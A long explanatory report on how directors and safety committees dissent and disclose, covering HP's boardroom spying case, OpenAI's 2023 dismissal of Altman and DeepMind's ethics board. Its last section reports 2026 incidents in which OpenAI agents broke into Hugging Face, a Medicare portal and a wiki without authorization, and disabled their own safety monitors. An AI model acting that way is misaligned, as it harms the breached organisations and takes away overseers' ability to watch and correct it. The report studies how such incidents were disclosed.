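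Tom Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, chaired the HP board's nominating and governance committee and knew in general terms about the investigation. He believed he and the chairman, Patricia Dunn, had agreed to deal with the culprit privately, get a promise that it would not happen again, and then tell the board, without naming anyone, that the matter was closed. By April the investigators had tentatively identified a long-serving director as the culprit. After consulting the chief executive, the lawyers and the head of the audit committee, Dunn decided to take the findings to the whole board.

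The board met on 18 May. The director explained what he had done and left the room. Perkins argued repeatedly that a private warning would have been enough for what he saw as a minor offence. After a heated discussion, the board voted by secret ballot to ask the director to resign. Perkins objected again, resigned and walked out, but the director whom the board had asked to resign refused.

HP reported Perkins's resignation on 22 May but gave no reason. Its general counsel and outside lawyers had advised that he had disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company.

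That summer Perkins learned that HP's investigators had obtained his phone records by having someone impersonate him. He pressed HP to correct its filing, and his lawyer took the matter to the SEC. HP disclosed more about the resignation on 6 September, after SEC staff had also questioned the filing. The spying became a national scandal. Dunn left the board, and prosecutors charged her and several others, though the charges were later dropped, according to *HP Settles Charges Over Board Shakeup* (2007).

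In May 2007 the SEC found that HP had broken the rule. Perkins had objected to taking the investigation's findings to the full board and to the majority's vote, and both objections concerned HP's governance and its policies on sensitive information. HP had also failed to give him a copy of its account. The SEC did not need to show that HP had meant to mislead anyone. HP settled without admitting the SEC's findings and paid no fine, according to AP's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director's resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007). It only had to promise not to break the rule again.

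SEC staff later turned the decision into general guidance, which PwC's *Section 217 Item 5.02* reproduces. An AI company would therefore struggle to pass off a safety dispute as a personal clash with the chief executive.

The case also shows how slowly the rule can work. Investors waited more than three months for an explanation, and the order came a year after the resignation. Perkins might have got a faster result by handing the board a letter as he left, because HP would have had to attach it to the filing. Speaking up in the meeting did help him, because the minutes recorded his "strong objections to the process" and the SEC quoted them in its order.

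A mistake like HP's may also give a director something to report to the SEC. A director worried about a danger that breaks no law may have no securities violation to report. But if the company hides why the director resigned, its filing about the resignation may be a violation, and the director can report it to the SEC with the protection of Rule 21F-17.

### How much outsiders learn

American companies do not generally have to publish how each director votes. In China, listed companies must disclose dissent by independent directors, so researchers can study what happens when outsiders learn of it. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) examines individual directors' votes from 2004 to 2012.

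Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal. Comparing companies with and without dissent would be misleading, because troubled companies probably put worse proposals to their boards. Directors with more reason to care about their careers, judged by age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of sanctions from regulators. Jiang and colleagues also found that dissent improved corporate governance, mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators reacted to what they learned from it.

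In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du, Hou and colleagues (2018) also studied Chinese directors who publicly objected to major board decisions, but found that these directors tended to lose more directorships. They suggest that companies may prefer directors who don't monitor them too closely. Investors reacted to the objections, as share prices fell at the companies involved but rose at other companies connected to the same directors.

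The two studies reach different conclusions about whether dissent is rewarded, but both suggest that it gives outsiders new information. Outsiders still have to interpret that information, because some dissenters may be protecting themselves as well as the company. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, another study of Chinese boards, found that independent directors voted against management more often after a regulator had punished someone in their network for negligence.

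American directors seldom resign in open protest. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (2024) summarises a study of more than 54,000 Form 8-K disclosures by S&P 500 companies. Outspoken departures made up about 0.1% of them, or some 50 cases over roughly eight years, which is very few for 500 large companies. The percentage is a share of all the disclosures, including those about financial results, mergers and much else, rather than of director departures alone. The study suggests several reasons for directors' silence, including concern for their reputations, reluctance to hurt colleagues and the fees they earn.

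*Upheaval in the Boardroom*, an older study by Dewally and Peck, compared American outside directors who announced their resignations with those who left quietly. Those who left quietly were mostly in their mid-sixties and retiring from professional life altogether. Those who went public were about ten years younger and still working. Half of them said they were too busy, and the other half criticised the company. So even a public announcement often reveals no dispute, and a director who leaves over safety but claims to be too busy will look like many others.

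Agrawal and Chen (2017) used companies' Form 8-K filings to find disputes involving directors. The companies performed poorly for up to a year before and after the disagreement (University of Alabama, *Boardroom Brawls*). This does not show that the disputes caused the poor results, since struggling companies may argue more.

None of these studies is about safety warnings. An investor can sell shares after reading that a director left over strategy, but a public health agency needs to know what the danger is. If a director's letter leaves out confidential information, the agency might learn only that it should start asking questions.

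### Staying on the board or leaving it

Resigning also removes one of the few people who can help. If one of the two dissenters in the biology example leaves, the next vote may be five to one. The former director won't know whether the company finishes the safeguards, and can't object if managers decide to release the model early. The replacement may be less willing to argue.

A director who resigns over serious wrongdoing without first trying to remedy it may breach a duty. In *In re Puda Coal* (2013), stockholders sued independent directors who had resigned after discovering that the chairman appeared to have taken the company's main business for himself. Leo Strine, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the case. He doubted that directors could quit in those circumstances without making the company sue or otherwise protect itself. The biology example involves no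 theft, and a director can generally resign at any time, but it would be sensible to ask for a remedy first and have the minutes record the request.

The best reply to this objection is that a director can threaten to resign without doing so. At a listed company, the majority knows it would have to explain a resignation to investors within four business days. If American investors react as the Chinese ones did, the share price might fall. The five directors might then agree to a fairly small concession, such as a 30-day deadline for the safeguards or a confidential briefing for a government agency. The threat is weaker at a private company such as OpenAI, because the company could announce the departure with a sentence of thanks and no explanation.

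It is hard to measure how often a threat to resign works. When one succeeds, the director stays and the company has no resignation to report, so studies based on Form 8-K filings mainly cover threats that failed. Perkins's walkout did not change HP's decision, but the board had already voted by then. A director should raise the possibility of resigning before the vote, while colleagues can still change their minds.

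A public resignation can also fail to persuade the majority. In April 2025 Jared Dourdeville resigned from the board of the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson in a critical letter, which the company filed with the SEC. His investment firm, a large stockholder, then campaigned against three of the remaining directors, but stockholders re-elected them. The insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer calls the resignation a cautionary tale for boards.

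Under SEC staff guidance on ordinary resignations, the company's filing deadline starts when a director gives notice of a decision to resign, even if the notice is spoken or conditional. Merely discussing the possibility does not start it. A director can therefore say "I am thinking about whether I can stay" without triggering a filing, but "I resign on Friday unless you call the government" may already require one. Threatening to leak the test result would be much riskier for the director than either statement, because it would use the company's secrets as leverage, as Simon Michael did at Shocking Technologies.

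If a threat to resign fails, resigning makes most sense when the director has no useful power left on the board and can give reasons that the company must publish. A director who still sits on the safety committee, or who might persuade two more colleagues next month, probably does more good by staying.

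## OpenAI in November 2023 and what the public was told

The four directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023 were a majority of the board, so unlike a director who has just been outvoted, they could decide what OpenAI revealed as well as who ran it. But they told staff and the public almost nothing about their reasons. The details came out over the next two and a half years, mostly through journalists, former insiders and a lawsuit.

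### Five days in November

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit then had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever sided with the three outside directors. On Friday 17 November they told Altman in a video call that he was fired, and they removed Brockman as chairman.

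OpenAI (2023) announced that day that the board had concluded Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples, so readers could not tell whether the problem was money, safety or something in Altman's private life. The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

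Executives and staff asked for reasons at once. The Wall Street Journal reported the following week that the executives had spent about 40 minutes pressing the directors for examples, and that the directors had refused, citing legal reasons. After consulting their lawyers, the directors reportedly said that Altman had been too deft for them to give a specific example. That account came from people close to the executives, who wanted Altman back, so it may be unfair to the directors. It is also hard to reconcile with the later revelation that the fourth director had sent the other three a 52-page memo full of examples.

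McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were calling staff and describing an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On the Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who had taken no part in the decision to fire Altman, told employees that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication.

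The directors also met the executive team, who warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner replied, in blunter terms, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. This is a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, since OpenAI exists to benefit humanity and not to preserve itself, but it was alarming for executives to hear from a board that would not explain what it had done.

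That same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever remembered a call that included Dario and Daniela Amodei. He was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. Toner later testified that the merger was worth considering among a set of difficult options, according to Field and Lopatto (2026).

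On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The signatories complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its allegations. Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

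### What the directors already knew

In March 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published the fullest press account of why Altman was fired, as an excerpt from her book about him. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* summarises the account point by point. Toner's interviews and the later testimony support much of it.

The first episode was the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the entire board had expressed extreme concern. In OpenAI's defence, it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history.

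OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review risky models before release. That winter Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, the directors learned of the test only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

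In the summer of 2023 the directors discovered that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies. Hagey reports that one director had overheard a remark about the fund at a dinner party. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and OpenAI has said he made no money from it.

A dispute over Toner's October 2023 paper followed. Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of it. According to Hagey, McCauley had not said this. Sutskever did not admire the paper either, and had at least once told Altman that he supported removing Toner. But by then Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

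After Sutskever raised his concerns with the outside directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots he provided came from Murati. He sent the directors the 52-page memo in a disappearing email, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

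One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati later testified that Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever, who had believed what Murati told him, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

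| Fact | When directors learned it | When the public learned it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the board first** | On or soon after 30 November 2022 | May 2024 | Toner's podcast interview |
| **Only one of three GPT-4 enhancements had safety approval** | Winter of 2022–23 | In general terms in May 2024, in detail in March 2025 | Toner's podcast interview, then Hagey's article |
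| **Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval** | Winter of 2022–23 | June 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told the New York Times |
| **Altman owned the startup fund** | Summer of 2023 | February 2024 | The news site Axios |
| **Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman** | Autumn of 2023 | Its existence in March 2025, its length and some contents in autumn 2025 | Hagey's article, then Sutskever's deposition |

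The directors had known the first four facts for months before they dismissed Altman, and had learned none of them from Murati. This matters for judging the most popular explanation of their silence.

### Why the directors stayed silent

According to Hagey, the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati. She writes that they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence against Altman (quoted by the blog manton, 2025). They had also been counting on Murati to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she led the executives' revolt instead.

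Murati had some reason to want protection. Hagey reports that after Murati criticised Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her criticism with the board. Sutskever's memo had a section on this titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Anyone who had helped the board would also be working for Altman again if he returned, as he did.

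But this explains only why the directors withheld the memo. They could have described the ChatGPT launch, the safety approvals, the India test and the startup fund without mentioning Murati or using anything she had given them. It also doesn't explain why, as Mowshowitz points out, they asked Murati to run the company without telling her why they had fired Altman. She was also texting with Altman that weekend. When he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

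The evidence that the directors were following legal advice is thinner. The Journal reported that they cited legal reasons, and Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that they had told almost nobody in advance except their legal team. They probably listened to their lawyers, but the advice is privileged and has not become public. Lawyers often tell a client who has just dismissed an executive to say as little as possible, because anything the client says can become evidence in a lawsuit. That is advice about risk, which a client may decide to ignore. There is no public evidence that a statute, court order or contract obliged the directors to withhold every example.

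The threat of litigation was real. Toner told the Journal in December 2023 that a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to get the directors to resign by warning that they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. Reuters reported during the crisis that some investors were considering a lawsuit. However, these threats were about the damage from firing Altman, and a board accused of causing that damage would normally want to show that it had good reasons for firing him. Fear of a defamation suit by Altman would better explain the directors' silence, but there is little evidence that they were thinking about one. When a lawyer asked Sutskever why he had worried about his memo leaking, he called it "a generalized concern".

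The evidence is strongest for poor preparation. In his deposition, Sutskever said the process was rushed because of the board's inexperience. He had named several people in the memo whom the directors might want to interview, but he could not recall the directors discussing this. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to some of them himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He also had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. Toner testified that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or looked at their personnel files. Murati, who had given the directors much of their evidence, testified that they had not followed a trustworthy process and had not been transparent.

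Some of these witnesses had reasons to criticise the process. Sutskever had changed sides during the crisis, still held a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But Toner had no obvious motive to make the board look careless, and the lawyers who later reviewed the firing also found that the board had acted hastily. The directors seem to have planned the dismissal in some detail without planning what to tell 770 employees the next morning.

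The directors' secrecy before the vote is easier to understand. Toner has said that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. That reason no longer applied once they told him on Friday. They still had good grounds to withhold the memo, but no one has shown that they had a legal duty to withhold everything else. They chose to do so anyway, probably because they were protecting a source, had cautious lawyers and had not prepared anything better to say.

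### The slow release of the details

Toner spoke first, in the Journal interview published on 7 December 2023. She said the directors had fired Altman because they could not trust him, not because of safety, but she gave no specific examples. By then she had left the board and could no longer vote on what OpenAI disclosed, though she still owed it confidentiality.

The next day a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and examined more than 30,000 documents. On 7 March, before the committee published anything, Isaac (2024) reported in the New York Times that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before it dismissed him. Murati disputed that she had approached the board, telling staff that she had only answered directors who contacted her and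 that Altman had already heard everything she told them. Either way, keeping her criticism of Altman secret could no longer protect her.

On 8 March OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. It was short, but it supported the former directors more than people sometimes remember:

- The statement of 17 November had accurately described the board's decision and its reasons.
- The board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman.
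- It had done so on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond.
- It had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The firm could have made the last finding even if it thought the dismissal was reasonable, because hardly any conduct short of a crime obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. The summary attributes the crisis to a loss of trust but does not describe what Altman had said or done to lose it. Zilis testified in 2026 that she was concerned about the removal of directors who had voted against Altman, but even more concerned that the firm had not, in her view, told the public what really happened. OpenAI, as the firm's client, decided how much to publish.

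WilmerHale also found that the decision did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. OpenAI relied heavily on this finding two months later, when Toner and McCauley said more publicly.

On 26 May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They wrote that Altman had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols, and that senior leaders had privately told them of "a toxic culture of lying". They also criticised OpenAI for not releasing WilmerHale's report to employees, the press or the public. Two days later Toner gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman had not told it that he owned the startup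 fund, and that on several occasions he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Bret Taylor, then chair of OpenAI's board, replied that he was disappointed to see Toner revisit these issues. He pointed to WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the firing, and to the overwhelming majority of employees who had wanted Altman back. Both points were accurate, but neither addressed Toner's complaint. She had already told the Journal that the issue was trust, not safety, and that Altman had been unreliable about many things, including safety reviews. WilmerHale and Toner could both be right, because a director can believe that a product is safe and still object to being misinformed about whether anybody checked it.

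Hagey's article appeared on 28 March 2025, and the most detailed confirmation came that autumn. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable purpose allowed his lawyers to question former directors under oath. Sutskever gave a deposition (recorded testimony before trial) on 1 October 2025, and parts of the transcript became public about a month later. When the lawyers read him passages from Hagey's article, he confirmed that he had been waiting for a friendlier board, but corrected a claim that he had expected employees to cheer.

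A former director can answer questions in a deposition without breaching the duty of confidentiality, because the law compels the answers. But a deposition is a poor way to inform the public. Sutskever gave his almost two years after the events, there was a lot he could not remember, and he was deposed only because a billionaire had sued over a different matter.

### What the jury heard

Before the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers restricted what each side could use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) barred Musk's lawyers from using testimony in which McCauley responded to quotations from Hagey's article. The article was hearsay because Hagey was not there to answer questions. The order let them question Toner about The Economist article, since she had helped write it. OpenAI's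 witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent law firm had investigated it independently.

Jurors watched video testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley in early May. Murati said that Altman was "creating chaos" by telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products (Local News Matters, 2026). McCauley said that the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe what Altman told them, and that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

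Reports of the testimony differ on how much each reason for the firing mattered. In one entry, Field and Lopatto describe the startup fund as the primary reason. Robertson and colleagues report that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" and said no single action caused the firing. The second version is more convincing because it matches Sutskever's memo and what Toner had said since 2023.

Testifying in person, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo at the board's request and said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. If so, Murati did more than answer a few questions as a worried employee, which may be another reason the directors were reluctant to discuss her role.

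Altman then testified that there had been "misunderstandings", criticised the way the board had removed him, and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he had not known about some of the specific accusations. That is plausible, because the directors had not raised their concerns with him before they voted.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive who failed to give it complete and reliable information, even if the product turned out to be safe. He assumed that Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, would prove their facts. His opinion supports the decision to dismiss Altman but does not show whether the directors should have explained it.

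On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that this disposed of both claims, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The time limit was three years. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the jury found that Musk, who sued in 2024, had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

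The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the board, whether the directors were right to dismiss him or whether they should have said more. The sworn testimony from the trial is still useful evidence on those questions.

### What the directors could lawfully have said that weekend

The duty of confidentiality would not have stopped the directors from saying more, because a board can authorise the release of its company's secrets. From Friday afternoon the board consisted of the four people who had voted to dismiss Altman. If they had agreed on a fuller statement, a court would probably have deferred to their decision to explain why they had replaced the chief executive.

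Defamation law did limit what the directors could safely say, because Altman could have sued them over accusations they had not checked. The risk depended on the audience. California protects statements made without malice between people who share an interest in the subject, which can cover an employer explaining a dismissal to its staff. It gives stronger protection to someone who asks a government agency to investigate. The public has no comparable interest in a company's staffing, so a press release gets less protection. But truth is always a defence, and Altman was famous enough that he would have had to prove the directors knew a claim was false or had serious doubts about it.

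The directors could most easily have disclosed that nobody warned them before ChatGPT launched. They knew this first-hand, the product was a year old, and no source needed protection, so they could have told anyone. Disclosing it would have embarrassed OpenAI, but so did the statement they published.

The directors could probably have described the safety approvals almost as freely. Toner had checked them herself. She could have told staff, and then the public, that Altman had claimed three approvals when there was only one, without describing the features or how the safety board tested them. Altman might have answered that he had made a mistake, so it would have been more careful to report what he said and what Toner found, without claiming that he had lied.

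The India test also involved Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI may have required both companies to keep joint product tests secret. The directors could have told an attorney general in confidence. Telling OpenAI's staff was probably safe too, although there were so many of them that the news would have reached a newspaper within hours. Before telling the public, the directors would have needed a lawyer to read the contract. They could also have avoided mentioning Microsoft and said only that they had learned by chance that a model had gone into testing without safety approval.

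The directors could lawfully have revealed Altman's ownership of the startup fund as long as they were precise. They could have said that he legally owned the fund and had not told the board, but they could not have suggested that he was taking the profits for himself, since they had no evidence of it.

The directors were right to be cautious about the memo. Publishing it would have been reckless because it contained private messages, exposed Murati, and included claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs that Sutskever had heard from her and never verified. He told the lawyers in 2025 that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But the directors could have told staff that several senior people had complained about Altman's honesty, with documents to support their complaints, and that an outside lawyer would investigate. They could have named Murati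 if she had agreed. They could also have told staff about the dispute over Toner's paper without using the memo, because the two people who could confirm it, McCauley and Sutskever, were both on the board.

The directors could have given an attorney general nearly all of this, including the memo, with a warning that much of it was second-hand. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, and either could have kept the material confidential and demanded more. The directors would have had good reason to leave out their lawyers' advice, to avoid giving up legal privilege. But a confidential report would not have persuaded employees, whose threat to leave forced the directors out.

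A fuller explanation might not have saved the board. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Some would have thought that failing to tell the board about ChatGPT was a poor reason to fire Altman, who had made it a success. But staff would at least have been judging the board's actual reasons, and Altman's allies would have found it harder to present the firing as a coup.

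The directors could no longer speak freely once they gave up their seats, because only the new board could then authorise a disclosure. OpenAI is not known to have taken legal action over Toner's podcast interview in May 2024, and it would have struggled to prove that the interview caused it a loss. But she took a legal risk by telling the public things that she and three colleagues could have authorised themselves to say in November 2023.

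## Safety committees and ethics boards that work in private

OpenAI's former directors gave their fullest explanations because they had to testify in a lawsuit. Most people who oversee AI safety never have to testify, so the public learns only what they choose or are allowed to say.

A member of a safety committee or ethics board may say nothing because the law requires silence, for example when they know something only from board papers. The company may also allow only the chief executive or the chair to talk to the press. Or the member may be free to discuss facts that are already public but prefer not to. Newspaper readers can't tell from the silence alone which of these reasons applies.

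### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014. The technology site The Information reported that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. One founder, Mustafa Suleyman, said in 2015 that the company would name the board's members, but it did not. The Guardian was still asking who they were in January 2017, and neither company is known to have published a membership list, minutes or any report of the board's work.

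Journalists later reported some of the missing details. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described a contract, signed before the sale, that would give the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk and Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* describe a 2015 meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which seems to have been the board's only one. By December of that year Musk had co-founded OpenAI, a direct rival. If Google had published the board members' names, outsiders could have asked about Musk's conflict of interest. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

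The law probably did not require Google to hide the members' names, since Suleyman probably would not have promised to publish them if it had. Members may have signed agreements to keep the discussions secret, but Google and DeepMind could have waived those agreements. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had a policy of secrecy or just never got round to an announcement.

In March 2019 Google announced an advisory council on AI ethics and published the names of its eight members. Staff objected to one of them, and Google cancelled the council just over a week after announcing it. DeepMind had already shown that an oversight body could work more openly. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers for its health business. The reviewers put their names to annual reports in 2017 and 2018, and the second report warned about the company's close relationship with Google. The panel ended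 after Google absorbed the health team.

### How the 2026 incidents came out

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. In 2026 the company's agents repeatedly got into systems without authorization, which gave the committee many incidents to discuss. OpenAI announced most of the known cases itself. The clearest exception was its agents' takeover of a German wiki. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI reportedly knew about the takeover for months, and that independent researchers revealed it.

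| What the agents did | When it happened | Who told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Uploaded files to public hosting sites** | October 2025 and January 2026 | OpenAI, on 16 September |
| **Took over a German wiki** | Months before September 2026 | Independent researchers, by early September |
| **Reached US government websites** | Probably May or June | OpenAI, by 25 September |
| **Entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal** | 18 June | OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, and the Australian government told the public about two weeks later |
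| **Broke into Hugging Face** | July | OpenAI, on 21 July |

The date for the US websites is an inference. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the known breakouts belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June.

The Hugging Face disclosure was quick but incomplete. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes more details that emerged in August, including how agents had been communicating beforehand. OpenAI published its own findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

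The Medicare case is the best documented. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave notice 84 days after the breach. OpenAI says it did not know about the breach for roughly the first eight weeks. It found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old logs after the Hugging Face break-in. Almost a month later, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments. During that month, Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, who said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

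Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. Services Australia read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on the 15th and did not ask OpenAI for details until the 22nd. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the late notice (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

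Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about the portal in August. A member who had heard would have had a better case for disclosure than the director in the biology example, because the breach had already happened, the agency that needed to know was easy to identify, and a short warning would have revealed nothing useful to a competitor. The American Law Institute's comment on warning the victims of a principal's illegal conduct might also have helped, but it is unclear whether an intrusion that nobody at the company intended counts as illegal conduct. The safest step would have been to press the committee to make the company send the email.

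On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for disclosing future incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases that involve other organisations can take longer, and OpenAI may delay publishing details for security reasons or to meet legal obligations. Employees who think an incident should be disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Fried and Sabin mention no role for the board's safety committee, which would be a natural place to send such an appeal.

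The procedure seems to have sped up OpenAI's disclosures. On 3 and 6 October, two of its agents switched off or removed systems monitoring them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, within twelve business days of the first. But those agents were working on OpenAI's own code, so there was no outside victim to notify. The Medicare breach would probably have gone on the slower track.

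### What the committee's members have said

In early September TechCrunch reported that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his views. The passage survives in a Ukrainian version of the story, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Kolter is not known to have commented since. OpenAI's public comments on the incidents came mainly from executives and research staff, such as Mark Chen. Kolter's most informative known statement about the committee's work came in testimony, when he said it had formally requested delays to two releases.

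The committee's role that autumn is also unclear. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) attributes both decisions to the company and does not mention the committee. The committee may have insisted on them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. The roundup also cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If staff sent those warnings through the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 requires, OpenAI's directors should have received them, but no director has said publicly whether they did.

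Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, has said far more in public. On 10 November he discussed the Hugging Face hack in a public lecture in Toronto, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). He told the audience that the past few months' events in the field were roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad. Six days later Patel (2026) published a long interview with him, *Paul Christiano*, in which he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

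In September, Christiano had estimated a 4% risk of losing control of AI over the next year. That figure and his later one of about 10% may not measure quite the same thing, but listeners could reasonably wonder whether two months of committee papers had alarmed him. He gave reasons that anyone could check, citing hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month and a finding by the evaluation group METR (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not reporting the board's views.

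That label does not reduce Christiano's duty of confidentiality, and one passage came closer to breaching it. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. The press had already covered researchers who used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code, so he may have been relying entirely on public reports. If the part about OpenAI came from committee papers, he had revealed confidential information. A listener cannot tell which source he used, and he could not admit to using committee papers without making the disclosure worse.

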